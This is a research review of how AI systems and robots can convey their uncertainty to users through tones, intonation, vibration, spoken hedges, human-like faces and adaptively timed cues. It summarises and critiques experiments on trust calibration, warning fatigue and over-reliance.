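Falling pitch might suggest doubt only to speakers of some languages. Pitch can change the meaning of a word in Mandarin and, to a lesser extent, in Japanese, but German and Portuguese mark accents mainly by loudness. In *Investigating Ways of Interpretations of Artificial Subtle Expressions Among Different Languages*, Komatsu, Prada and colleagues (2015) therefore tested this with a similar online game played by 117 volunteers. The 24 suggestions were in English, and half ended with a falling tone. Players again got no explanation or feedback.

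| Mother tongue | People | Rejected after flat tone (of 12) | Rejected after falling tone (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 44 | 3.27 | 6.45 |
| Japanese | 26 | 3.62 | 6.27 |
| German | 23 | 3.69 | 5.83 |
| Mandarin | 24 | 3.67 | 6.13 |

Across all languages, people rejected more suggestions when these ended with a falling tone (p < 0.01), and the size of the increase didn't differ significantly between languages. This is better evidence than the 2010 experiment because it comes from six times as many people. The tone may still work better in some languages than in others, because a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups of about 25. All the volunteers also understood English, which the researchers acknowledge may have influenced the results. People still followed about half of the suggestions that ended with a falling tone.

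Cues that don't rely on hearing also seem to convey a system's confidence. In *Vibrational Artificial Subtle Expressions to Convey System's Confidence Level to Users*, Komatsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2019) found that people could tell a system's confidence from how a smartphone vibrated, and they report earlier successes with small lights and robot movements.

A beep may also be quicker to interpret than speech. This is the main finding of *Response Times when Interpreting Artificial Subtle Expressions are Shorter* (Komatsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2017), which compared the beeps with human-like speech sounds. Quick interpretation matters to a driver approaching a junction, but faster responses aren't necessarily better.

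### Beep, intonation or words

*How Can We Live with Overconfident or Unconfident Systems?* (Komatsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2012) compares the three kinds of sound most directly. Twenty students played the coin game three times, now with a simulated car navigation system making the suggestions. In one game, the suggestions ended with the flat or falling beep. In another, the voice said either a quick "ichiban!" ("number one!") with falling pitch or a slow "i..chi..ba..n?" with rising pitch. In the third, the system added words that meant "definitely" or "I guess so".

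For ten of the students, confident suggestions were always right and doubtful ones always wrong. For the other ten, half the suggestions were right whichever signal came with them. After each game, students rated the system on 18 statements, for a total score between 18 and 126.

| Confidence signals | Beep | Intonation | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 58.2 | 75.1 | 68.1 |
| Worthless | 60.0 | 49.4 | 48.6 |

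Students liked the human-like expressions better than the beep when the signals were accurate, and worse when they were worthless. All four differences were significant, while ratings of the beep hardly changed. Komatsu and colleagues therefore recommend beeps, since no real system can always detect its own errors and a mistaken beep annoys people less than a mistaken "definitely".

However, real confidence signals are seldom worthless either. If ratings changed steadily between the two extremes, words would overtake the beep about halfway, and intonation would overtake it sooner. A stable rating also isn't clearly an advantage. Students who gave a system lower ratings for its meaningless signals were responding sensibly, and they didn't do this with the beep. The total also measures liking more than trust, since it counts statements such as "This system is lovable" alongside statements about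 reliability.

The type of signal made no detectable difference to how many coins students found or how many suggestions they accepted. But a study of 20 people is too small to show that beeps, intonation and words work equally well. Suppose a typical student accepts two more or two fewer suggestions in ten with one signal than with another (a standard deviation of 2). Even if the average difference were zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.9 to +0.9 for all 20 students, and from about −1.4 to +1.4 for the ten with accurate signals. The effect that interested the researchers in 2010, among players who hadn't noticed the tones, was only 1.15 suggestions in ten. To show that two cues are equivalent, researchers must decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then test enough people to rule out a larger one.

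The reported test of acceptance also averages over confident and doubtful suggestions. A clearer signal should make people accept more of the confident suggestions and fewer of the doubtful ones, and these changes would cancel out in the average. The published analysis doesn't include the relevant test, which is whether the gap in acceptance between the two depends on the type of signal.

Feedback probably also made the signals' results more alike. Unlike in the 2010 game, students saw after every choice whether they had found the coin, so within a few rounds they could learn how much to rely on any signal if they could tell its two versions apart. The result fits the idea that the medium matters little once people know the message, but it doesn't show how well people understand each signal when they first hear it, which is when words should have the greatest advantage.

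### Pitch and hesitation have no fixed meaning

In the 2012 experiment, the beep expressing uncertainty fell in pitch, while the voice expressing it rose. Both choices were reasonable, since a rising voice sounds like a question and earlier work had linked falling beeps to negative states. So designers can't take a rule such as "falling pitch means unsure" from one kind of sound and apply it to another. Even for beeps, the rule depends on the setting. In a 2005 experiment, listeners took a computer's short falling tones as agreement and its long flat ones as hesitation.

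Copying human hesitation is also risky. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) had people take turns naming pictured objects with a voice agent. Thirty people heard a fluent agent, and 26 heard one that said "uh" or "um" before the names. At the start, both groups rated their agent similarly for competence and dependability. After the game, the fluent agent's ratings dropped significantly, while the hesitant agent's stayed about the same.

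Adding "um" to express doubt might therefore lead people to rate a system as more capable. But the hesitations in this experiment were part of the agent's general manner and didn't mark some names as less certain than others. People may respond differently when a usually fluent voice hesitates over one answer. In the periscope study, people were better at judging advice when the assistant's tone of voice marked its doubtful answers.

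### Slowing down when the answer is doubtful

A change in the voice can both signal doubt and make the answer easier to check. Nowrin and Vertanen (2024), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, tested this on dictation, where a person speaks a sentence and the computer reads back what it understood. Listeners often miss mistakes in the read-back. In a study the paper cites, sighted people missed about half of them at 200 words per minute, a typical speed for synthetic speech.

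The 48 participants each dictated 40 short sentences to Google's speech recogniser, ten in each of four versions of the system. They heard each result read back once and judged whether it contained an error. When the recogniser's confidence score was below a threshold, one version slowed the read-back to 140 words per minute and another played a one-second beep before it. Participants learned what the signal meant before they started.

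| Version | Correct judgements | Time to listen and decide |
|---|---|---|
| Always normal speed | 80% | 4.52 s |
| Always slow | 76% | 5.43 s |
| Slow only when uncertain | 85% | 4.85 s |
| Beep only when uncertain | 79% | 5.42 s |

Selective slowing was significantly better than slowing everything, but its advantages over normal speed (p = 0.1) and the beep (p = 0.2) could be due to chance.

People who heard the beep did no better than those without it, which is disappointing given how much information the beep contained. In a pilot study, the chosen threshold had flagged 85% of the results that contained errors and 25% of those that didn't. If it did as well in the main study, someone who ignored the words and judged each sentence only by whether there was a beep would have been right between 75% and 85% of the time, about as often as people who listened without any cue. Combining the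 beep with careful listening should have worked better than either alone.

One explanation is that both the beep and the slower speech warned people about a sentence, but the slower speech also gave them more time to hear each word. Finding the exact mistake remained hard in every version. Participants located only 49% of the errors, and only 2% of those where the recogniser had inserted an extra word. Nowrin and Vertanen note that all participants were sighted native speakers of English, and that many probably sat in quiet rooms with nothing else to do. Noise, driving or an unfamiliar accent might change the results.

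### Listening compared with reading

Readers can reread a sentence, skip ahead or stop to think, while speech continues at its own pace. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, measured how much this matters when people decide whether to accept an AI's answer. They recruited 75 people for each of seven versions of a question-answering assistant. Each person judged the assistant's answers to 40 factual questions, half of which were wrong, and earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer but lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

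Some people heard only the answer. Others also heard a confidence figure, as in "I am 37 percent confident that the answer is", which the researchers had adjusted to match the model's accuracy more closely. The remaining versions added evidence from Wikipedia to the confidence figure, and two of these also appeared on screen.

| What came with the answer | Correct decisions, by ear | Correct decisions, on screen |
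|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | – |
| Confidence figure | 68.1% | – |
| Figure and a summary of the evidence | 71.3% | – |
| Figure and one sentence of evidence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Figure and a whole paragraph | 70.4% | 77.6% |

The spoken confidence figure improved decisions by 11 percentage points, which is good evidence that a spoken cue can work when the AI's confidence is informative. One sentence of evidence helped further, and it worked about as well spoken as written. A paragraph of evidence took 30 to 40 seconds to hear, and people did significantly worse listening to it than reading it. Nearly 65% of listeners found it too long, while over 85% of readers thought the length was right. Nobody saw the confidence figure alone on screen, so the experiment doesn't show whether a figure alone works better spoken or written.

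The quoted evidence also misled people. Asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the assistant answered Saint Anthony of Padua with 37% confidence and quoted a sentence about his birth and religious order that didn't mention adoption. Such plausible passages accounted for 60 to 65% of the mistakes people made when they had explanations. Even with the best spoken version, people accepted 34% of wrong answers, compared with 40% when given only the confidence figure.

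Speech may also affect how much risk people take. In a crowdsourced experiment on uncertain forecasts, people made more risky decisions when a synthetic voice presented much of the information alongside a chart. They were less confident when text presented that information instead. A higher-pitched voice made people slightly more confident in their decisions, but other differences between voices had little effect, and speech didn't increase trust.

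In these studies the system estimated its own uncertainty, but *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* (Frijns, Hirschmanner and colleagues, 2024) examines mistakes that go undetected by the system. Without any confidence signal, people can catch these only if the system shows them its interpretation. In a Vienna museum, 31 visitors arranged six objects, such as wood glue and a measuring tape, on the shelves of a cupboard. A Pepper robot, a humanoid with a tablet on its chest, scanned the cupboard with its camera and presented the arrangement it had detected in speech, as a picture on the tablet, or both. Every visitor tried all three.

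The robot's object detection was real and made at least one mistake in 58 of 122 scans, usually by missing an object. Visitors correctly judged whether the robot had made an error in 84 of 93 interactions (90.3%), so all three formats supported error detection. Five of the nine misjudgements happened with speech alone and two with each of the other formats, but these numbers are too small to show that speech alone is worse.

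In three of the five speech cases, visitors did not report an object that the robot had left out. One visitor confirmed that a spoken description was correct when it left out three objects. Frijns and colleagues suggest that people can reasonably call a spoken list correct if each statement in it is true, whereas they expect a picture to match the whole shelf. Viewers can also notice the gap that a missing object leaves in a picture, but listeners have to remember which objects the voice has mentioned.

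Twenty-three of the 31 visitors preferred speech and picture together, seven preferred the picture, and one preferred speech. Some worried about mishearing or forgetting what they heard, and others valued the double confirmation. Visitors also reported less frustration with the combination. The task was easy, though, with only six objects in plain view most of the time and no harm if the robot got one wrong. Some visitors hid objects to see whether the robot would find them, and people looking for failures probably notice more of them.

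### Where sound fits the task

Sound is most useful when a person is looking at the evidence. If Ana's expenses app read each total aloud, she could keep looking at the receipt and compare the two. A falling tone after a doubtful total would prompt her to check the receipt again. The same tone would help her much less while driving, when she couldn't examine the receipt and might forget the total before she parked.

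Spoken descriptions of places are harder to use. Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024), in *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving*, had 41 beginners watch a simulated race car drive itself while an AI coach explained the best path. Those who heard instructions such as "Move the car to the left edge of the track" said they had to guess where the edge began. Spoken instructions brought people closer to the ideal path than watching without explanation. When the coach also explained its reasons aloud, the improvement was no longer significant, and people said the amount of information was overwhelming. Combining the same spoken reasons with a green line projected on the track produced a significant improvement. These comparisons are rough, with about ten people in each group, but they suggest that a voice can warn a radiologist that something in a scan is doubtful, while a mark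 on the image would better show where.

Noise can make a sound cue hard to hear, and may have done so with the tone in the drone study. Vibration might replace a beep for someone holding a phone. A spoken sentence gives listeners more chances to catch the meaning than a half-second tone does, and it can include the next step. For instance, the voice interface for nuclear inspectors in *Second Chances* expressed uncertainty by suggesting or requiring a second measurement of a container's seal.

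Spoken hedges take time because a listener can't skim them. If Ana's app added a two-second hedge to each of eighty totals, she would spend nearly three minutes listening to the hedges, compared with 40 seconds for half-second tones. *The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026) proposes that navigation assistants match the strength of their spoken hedges to their confidence, but cautions that repeated warnings can tire people and weaken their trust in reliable directions.

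## Faces, avatars and other human-like signals

People already express doubt with a rising voice, so designers can use it and other human signs to convey a system's uncertainty. *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists shrugs, frowns, hesitation and upturned palms, and cites research in which listeners made reasonable estimates of how unsure a speaker was. Human-like cues would need no explanation if people read them as easily in a machine as in a person.

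However, people tend to overestimate a machine that seems human, as Komatsu and colleagues warned, so a cue meant to lower trust could raise it. Both effects can occur at once, because recognising doubt in a voice raises $d'$, while finding the machine more personable may push $c$ towards acceptance.

Human-like signals can also convey something the designer didn't intend. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues found that listeners judge how certain and how honest a speaker is from the same pattern in the voice (*Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, 2021). An AI that sounds unsure may therefore sound less honest too.

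Many of these signs are also vague. A shrug, for example, shows that something is doubtful but not what. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on robot movement, makes a similar criticism of earlier methods, most of which reduced uncertainty to a yes or no, a single probability or one hesitant gesture. It also describes a more informative method, in which a robot that can't complete a task uses movement to show what it is trying to do and what physically prevents it.

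### The periscope experiment

Carter and colleagues designed their periscope study to separate a human appearance from a human signal. They cite a 2007 meta-analysis of 25 studies that gives reason to doubt that appearance matters much. Human-like faces explained only about 2% of the variation in trust, whether measured by questionnaire or by behaviour.

The analysis covers 93 of the 98 students who took part. Each student judged whether each of 96 ships was a warship or a merchant vessel and which of eight directions it was heading. An assistant called SAM gave its answer aloud and in icons on the screen, and was right half the time. Students could accept the answer or reject it and enter their own, and they got feedback after every ship.

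SAM's picture was either a camera lens, inspired by the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, or the face of a humanoid robot. Fifty online workers had compared ten robot faces, and the researchers used the one that the workers most often chose as more competent and trustworthy. SAM's voice came from recordings of a man, which the researchers altered to sound slightly robotic. It had three versions:

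- The flat voice never changed its intonation.
- The meaningful voice fell in pitch throughout when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the voice rose, as in a question, on the part that was wrong (the type of ship or its heading).
- The random voice rose on one part and fell on the other for every ship, and chance decided which.

The published account swaps "upward" and "downward" in places, but the researchers evidently meant the rising, questioning tone to express doubt.

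| | Overall $d'$ | $d'$, first 16 ships | $d'$, last 16 ships | Confidence in accepted advice (1–7) | Trust questionnaire | Human-likeness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat voice | 2.06 | 1.63 | 2.13 | 4.99 | 4.55 | 0.93 |
| Random voice | 2.16 | 1.59 | 1.70 | 4.97 | 4.90 | 1.65 |
| Meaningful voice | 4.54 | 3.16 | 3.85 | 5.79 | 5.39 | 2.02 |
| Camera lens | 2.87 | – | – | 5.17 | 4.93 | 1.56 |
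| Robot face | 3.06 | – | – | 5.36 | 4.93 | 1.46 |

Someone with no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice would accept about 85% of right advice and 15% of wrong advice at a $d'$ of 2.06, and about 99% and 1% at a $d'$ of 4.54.

Carter and colleagues report Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. For $d'$, the factor for the meaningful voice against either of the other voices was above $10^{17}$, while the factor for the face was 3.7 in favour of no effect, which is only moderate evidence. On the trust questionnaire, there was strong evidence that the meaningful voice beat the flat one (a factor of 56) but negligible evidence that it beat the random one (1.2). The paper's abstract nevertheless calls the evidence decisive for all three measures of trust.

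### When human-likeness should help

Carter and colleagues explain the result with their theory, the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model. They define trust as a person's confidence that they can predict a machine's errors. The person expects the machine to do well or badly in a given situation, then becomes more confident if the expectation was right and less confident if it was wrong. With experience, the person learns the conditions in which the machine fails.

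On this account, a human-like feature improves trust calibration only if it gives people information about the situation that helps them predict failures. A human appearance alone may raise trust at first, but the extra trust should fade as people see the machine make mistakes. Carter and colleagues mention a study in which beginners placed more trust in robots with human-like head movements until they understood what the robots could do.

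Part of this theory is true almost by definition. A signal unrelated to whether the advice is right can help only by making people look harder at the evidence, as the randomly placed hedges in Kim's experiment may have done. The random voice had no such effect on $d'$, perhaps because every recommendation contained exactly one doubtful-sounding part, so none stood out.

The theory also implies that a signal in any medium can improve calibration if it shows how likely an error is. Carter and colleagues therefore expect non-human signals to work too, and suggest that the advantage of a human signal is that people understand it intuitively. Their experiment doesn't test this advantage. They told the students who heard the meaningful voice that SAM expressed certainty and uncertainty, and made them practise until they could tell three examples of each apart. The other two groups had no such training.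 Nobody heard a beep or saw a red dot that marked the same errors, so a non-human signal might have worked equally well after the same practice.

The meaningful voice was also more accurate than a real system could be, because it marked every error and never raised a false alarm. A student who accepted or rejected SAM's advice using only a signal as accurate as the speech recogniser's in Nowrin and Vertanen's pilot study would have a $d'$ of 1.71, lower than that of the students who heard the flat voice. Such a signal might still help students who combined it with what they saw through the periscope, but by much less than the published gap of 2.5.

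### What the students could see for themselves

SAM's errors followed a pattern that students could have discovered without listening to its tone. SAM was right about every ship in clear conditions, half of those in haze and none in fog. It was right about two-thirds of the near ships and one-third of the far ones. Since there were 16 ships for each combination of visibility and range, in haze SAM must have been right about every near ship and wrong about every far one.

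The researchers had told all the students that SAM worked well in clear conditions, struggled in haze and did worst in fog, especially at long range. A student who accepted every recommendation in clear conditions, none in fog and a random half in haze would accept 40 of the 48 right recommendations and 8 of the 48 wrong ones, which gives a $d'$ of 1.93. The groups with the flat and random voices scored 2.06 and 2.16, about the same as this student, who used only the weather.

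This complicates the theory a little. Students could see the conditions in which SAM failed and got feedback 96 times, which is how Carter and colleagues think people learn to predict errors. But the group with the random voice hardly improved, and there was negligible evidence that the group with the flat voice did. The meaningful voice therefore saved students from having to work out information that was already available to them. This is a good reason for designers to add a cue, since many users won't study a system long enough to discover when it fails.

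From the first 16 ships to the last 16, $d'$ rose by 0.69 for the group with the meaningful voice and by 0.50 for the group with the flat voice. Carter and colleagues conclude that it improved with experience only for the meaningful voice, but their test of whether the groups improved at different rates favoured no difference, by about nine to one. Much of the meaningful voice's advantage was already present in the first 16 ships, as expected if it came from the training.

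The overall score of 4.54 is also hard to reconcile with the scores of 3.16 and 3.85 for the first and last blocks of 16 ships. If all three came from the same six block scores, the four middle blocks must have averaged about 5.1, and the students would have improved greatly and then got much worse. More likely, the researchers calculated the overall and block scores in different ways. In the block scores, the lead over the flat voice is 1.5 to 1.7 rather than 2.5, but it is still very large.

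The finding that the face made no difference is harder to interpret. Students rated the robot face no more human-like than the camera lens, and slightly lower on average. Carter and colleagues then showed both pictures to 17 other people, who rated the face as much more human-like (16.1 against 9.9, on a different scale). They argue that people need a comparison to use the rating scale properly. That may be right, although students' ratings on the same scale differed between the voices, and each student heard only one voice. Users of a real product also usually see only one version.

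SAM also had a man's name and voice in every version, so even the version with a camera lens was fairly human-like. The robot face was a still picture that never looked doubtful, unlike the cartoon-eyed drone in Okamura and Yamada's experiment. It could make SAM seem more or less capable in general but could not flag a particular error. Carter and colleagues also report $d'$ but not $c$, and $d'$ would not show whether the face made students accept more advice of every kind.

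### A shrug and a heartbeat in the car

In a driving simulator experiment published in 2013, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath used an icon of a face to show when a semi-automated car was uncertain. Krüger, Driessen and colleagues (2020), in *Feeling Uncertain*, describe the icon as a confused face reaching out with open palms, while Carter and colleagues call it a shrugging cartoon character. Carter and colleagues report that drivers who saw it trusted the car more, matched their reliance to its abilities better and responded faster than drivers who didn't. Krüger and colleagues add that drivers understood the system better and were more aware of their surroundings.

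The sign of doubt may have raised trust because a driver who can count on the car to signal uncertainty has good reason to relax the rest of the time. In that case, trust can be both greater and better calibrated.

Carter and colleagues attribute the benefit to the information in the shrug, not to its human shape. The study compared the icon with no icon, so the result fits their explanation but can't confirm it. Comparing the icon with a plain warning triangle shown at the same moments would have helped to separate the effect of the warning from that of the human gesture.

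Other researchers have used a signal from the body instead of the face. Kunze (2019), in *Automation transparency*, found that displaying a car's uncertainty helped drivers calibrate their trust and take over more safely. Krüger and colleagues describe the display as the peak of a heartbeat graph, which pulsed at 50 beats per minute when the car was reliable and up to 140 when it was not, with the number alongside. Unlike a shrug, a pulse can show many levels of doubt. Most people know that a racing heart suggests trouble, but they probably don't know how much trouble 110 beats per minute represents.

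The display significantly increased drivers' workload and interfered with their other tasks. Krüger and colleagues describe another experiment by Kunze's team in which lights at the edge of vision, with vibration for the highest level of uncertainty, were less demanding for drivers than a display they had to look at directly. A human-like picture has no advantage here, because the driver must still look at it.

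### How a human manner makes answers more believable

The human signal in the car and the periscope marked uncertainty, but most human-like features of chatbots don't. A pleasant voice or friendly tone accompanies every answer, good or bad, and these features seem mainly to make people more likely to believe the answers.

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) reports an experiment in which 2,165 American adults asked a simulated chatbot 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Some only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The answers opened with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

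People who heard the voice found the system more human-like and rated its answers as slightly more accurate. By a rough calculation from the published model, a typical participant would call about 38% of the answers "completely accurate" with the voice and 33% without it. The voice didn't affect how trustworthy people found the system overall, or how likely they said they were to check its answers.

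The published standard error for the accuracy effect (0.004, giving $p < 0.001$) looks too small. Participants differed so much in how generously they rated answers that a standard error of about 0.035 would be normal for a sample of this size. The effect would still be significant with that figure, but much less strongly. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) later analysed 1,485 of the same participants and found an effect of similar size, with a realistic margin of error, that was significant at the 0.05 level.

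Using "I" had less influence than the voice. In the 2024 analysis, it raised accuracy ratings for answers about medication and lowered them for answers about careers, but the 2026 analysis found no effect on accuracy. People may have stopped reading an opening phrase that was the same 20 times in a row, whereas they heard the voice throughout each answer.

Cohn and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether age affects how people rate an AI system. Participants aged 18 to 26 rated the system as less human-like, less trustworthy and less accurate than average. Those aged 58 to 77 rated it as more human-like than average but its answers as less accurate. The voice raised ratings of both human-likeness and accuracy in all four generations, so designers can't assume that younger users' greater scepticism protects them from the influence of a pleasant voice.

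As far as the researchers knew, all the answers in these two analyses were correct. Higher accuracy ratings were therefore closer to the truth, and the data can't show whether a voice also makes people believe wrong answers.

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar directly tested whether people believe an AI's errors. Their 477 participants each sent one question to an AI health assistant that gave false information. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State University). Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

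Liao and Sundar trace this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the common belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational manner makes people less likely to think of this belief, which removes one reason for caution. This could be a problem for human-like warnings, because the more naturally a chatbot expresses doubt, the less it may remind people that they are dealing with a machine.

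The experiment also varied whether people were warned about the answer or could check it. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group could click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, a third had to click it before continuing, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. When clicking was optional, nearly half the participants did so.

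People who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the optional button may look more effective than it was. The compulsory button avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to it. The button and the icon also differed in content, since the icon gave a general caution, whereas the button let people check the specific answer they were reading. All the answers were false, so the experiment can't show whether checking would also have restored people's confidence in a true answer.

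### Warmth affects belief in right answers too

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions each, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Participants got a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong, and could look things up. One group got neutral answers. For the other, the researchers had the chatbot rewrite the same answers with emojis and emotional words, and they added "Amazing question!" at the start and a friendly offer of more help at the end.

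The warm version roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer ($p = 0.03$), which is the result Yazan and colleagues emphasise. It also nearly doubled the odds that people agreed with a right answer ($p = 0.057$). The two effects are almost the same size, although only the first is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Warmth seems to have shifted $c$ towards acceptance without much effect on how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

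Warmth also didn't significantly reduce accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who would have picked a different wrong option could switch to the chatbot's without becoming less accurate. People rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.78 out of 7 compared with 5.66 for the warm one, so the difference between a warm chatbot and a truly impersonal one might be larger.

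The warm style had no detectable effect on whether people checked, which depended mostly on the person. A browser extension recorded that 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none of them. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. People who never check most need a cue, and a friendly manner gives them no reason to start checking.

### Choosing a human-like cue

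Suppose Ana's expenses app had a cartoon accountant that smiled beside every total. At most, the smile would make her more inclined to accept all the totals, without helping her judge any particular receipt. If the accountant shrugged beside doubtful totals, she could tell which ones to check, and she would probably understand the gesture at first sight. But she wouldn't know whether the problem was a digit, the currency or the date unless the app added a few words.

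The shrug would need to be right fairly often, because people rated worthless human-like signals poorly in the 2012 comparison with beeps. If the app can't identify its doubtful readings with some success, its designer would do better to leave the accountant out. A shrug at a correct total would annoy Ana, and a smile at a misread one might stop her from checking it.

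## Deciding when to show the cue

Designers also have to decide when to show a cue, because even a well-made shrug won't help Ana if she has stopped looking at it by the fiftieth receipt. A cue can appear all the time, with every answer the AI is unsure of, or only when the person seems to be relying on the AI wrongly.

| When the cue appears | What the system must estimate | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
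| Always | Nothing for a fixed disclaimer, the AI's current reliability for an indicator | People stop noticing it |
| With every doubtful answer | Which answers are likely to be wrong | Needless warnings tire people |
| Only when reliance seems wrong | The AI's reliability, the person's skill and the person's behaviour | A wrong estimate leads to a missing or misleading cue |

### Constant cues and warning fatigue

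A constant cue is simple to provide and doesn't interrupt people, but they can easily overlook it. In Okamura and Yamada's drone study, a reliability indicator was always on the screen, yet participants who got no additional cue still left most of the storm inspections to the drone. Fukuchi and Yamada add that constant cues can annoy people, especially if a robot speaks them.

Marking only the doubtful answers reduces the number of cues, but many may still be needless. In Nowrin and Vertanen's pilot, the speech recogniser flagged 85% of faulty results and 25% of correct ones. If Ana's app did the same, it would mark about 43 wrong totals and 13 right ones on 100 faded receipts. On 100 crisp receipts, it would mark about two wrong totals and 24 or 25 right ones, so more than nine marks in ten would be false alarms. As an AI makes fewer errors, a growing share of its warnings will be needless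 unless it also gets better at detecting its errors.

Medical software shows what can happen when people get many warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to 1.27 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of visits they handled made no detectable difference.

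Ancker and colleagues considered two reasons why people ignore warnings. People may get too many to pick out the useful ones, or they may get used to a warning by seeing it often. If familiarity were the cause, clinicians would respond to a new reminder less each month, but the researchers found no such decline for six new reminders. Familiarity may still matter in some settings, because they cite another study in which clinicians' response to messages about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

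A new colour or icon might help if people are bored with the old one, but if they are overloaded, designers should remove the uninformative warnings. Ancker's results support removal, though clinicians who got more reminders may have differed in other ways, and the reminders were about patients' care, not errors by an AI.

### One sentence for over-trust and under-trust

A program that shows a cue only after poor choices can avoid many needless warnings. Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested this in both directions with the pothole task in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*. They kept only the verbal cue because it had strongly changed behaviour in earlier testing. This experiment and a later one on drone navigation did not retest the triangle, the tone or the cartoon drone, so neither adds to the ranking of the four cues.

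Seventy people inspected 24 checkpoints, eight in each of three periods of weather. Half of them had good weather, then a storm, then good weather again, and the other half had a storm, then good weather, then another storm. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in the storm. Thirty-two other people, who inspected everything by hand, were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in the storm.

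In the storm, the program used the rule from the first experiment and gave a cue to people who kept choosing Auto. In good weather, it gave the same cue to people who kept choosing Manual. The balloon's wording, "This choice might not be a good idea", suited both errors because it referred to the person's choice and there were only two options. A warning that the drone might be wrong would have led people who already trusted it too little to trust it even less.

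| Weather and group | Manual rate, first period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good: no cue | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Good, storm, good: cue | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Storm, good, storm: no cue | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Storm, good, storm: cue | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

The cue had its clearest effect in the storm that followed good weather, when people with the cue inspected half of the checkpoints by hand, compared with 28% for people without it. As people with the cue changed their behaviour, they triggered fewer cues. The average share of people who got one fell from 48% at the third to fifth checkpoints of the storm to 19% at the last three. They also went back to using the drone when the weather cleared, which the first experiment couldn't test.

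The cue had much less effect elsewhere. For the other half of the participants, who started in a storm, the manual rate in that storm was practically the same with and without it. They had not yet had any good weather to make them rely on the drone, and they were already inspecting nearly half of the checkpoints by hand. Even without a cue, this group doubled its manual rate between the good weather and the final storm. Okamura and Yamada suggest that 16 checkpoints had taught them enough about the drone.

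The evidence for the cue is weaker than the published conclusions suggest. Okamura and Yamada tested whether each group changed its behaviour with the weather, but not whether people with the cue differed from people without it. Based on the published standard errors, the 22-percentage-point gap between the groups in the middle storm is only just significant (p of about 0.05), and the other gaps could easily be due to chance.

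The evidence on performance is even weaker. In that middle storm, Okamura's dissertation reports a team $d'$ of 1.25 with the cue and 1.12 without it, a difference smaller than its standard error. The conference paper reports 1.29 and 1.02 for what is evidently the same experiment, and that larger difference is still just short of significant.

Correcting under-trust would also have helped little in this task. People were nearly as accurate as the drone in good weather, so giving the drone ten more of every hundred inspections would add only half a correct report on average. In the storm, moving 22 of every hundred inspections from the drone to the person would add about six correct reports.

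The small difference in good weather also shows why a system needs to know the individual's skill. Based on a group average, the program treated the drone as better than everyone. Individual scores varied widely, partly by chance, and some participants were probably better than the drone. The balloon would have discouraged those participants from making a good choice.

The reported rates imply roughly five cues per person over an average nine-minute flight, which is too few to show whether people would tire of the balloon.

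### Cues for someone who is steering

Okamura's navigation study used a continuous control task instead of separate inspections. Participants had to keep a drone on a winding 10-kilometre course. An autopilot steered, but they could take over at any time with the arrow keys, and control returned to the autopilot 1.5 seconds after the last key press. The weather was good for the first third, stormy for the second and good again for the last.

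Because there was no single click to judge, the program checked every 0.12 seconds whether the person or the autopilot was steering. If the autopilot had steered for more than half of the last 12 seconds, the program counted the person as relying on it. When the person relied on the autopilot but manual steering was better in that weather, or the reverse, a message appeared in front of the drone saying that choosing the current mode might not be appropriate. Okamura worded the message indirectly so that people would reconsider their choice instead of just obeying.

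Of 36 recruits, 32 stayed close enough to the course for the analysis, 15 with the cue and 17 without.

| Group | Manual steering, good weather | Storm | Good weather again | Average distance off course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 3.51 m |
| Cue | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 2.39 m |

The autopilot alone strayed 2.72 metres on average, and people who steered by hand the whole way strayed 3.06. On average, the group without the cue strayed more than both, and the group with it strayed less than both. Only the difference between these two groups came close to statistical significance (p = 0.06). The dissertation reports that difference as 2.77 standard deviations, but its printed test statistic implies about 0.9, which is still large.

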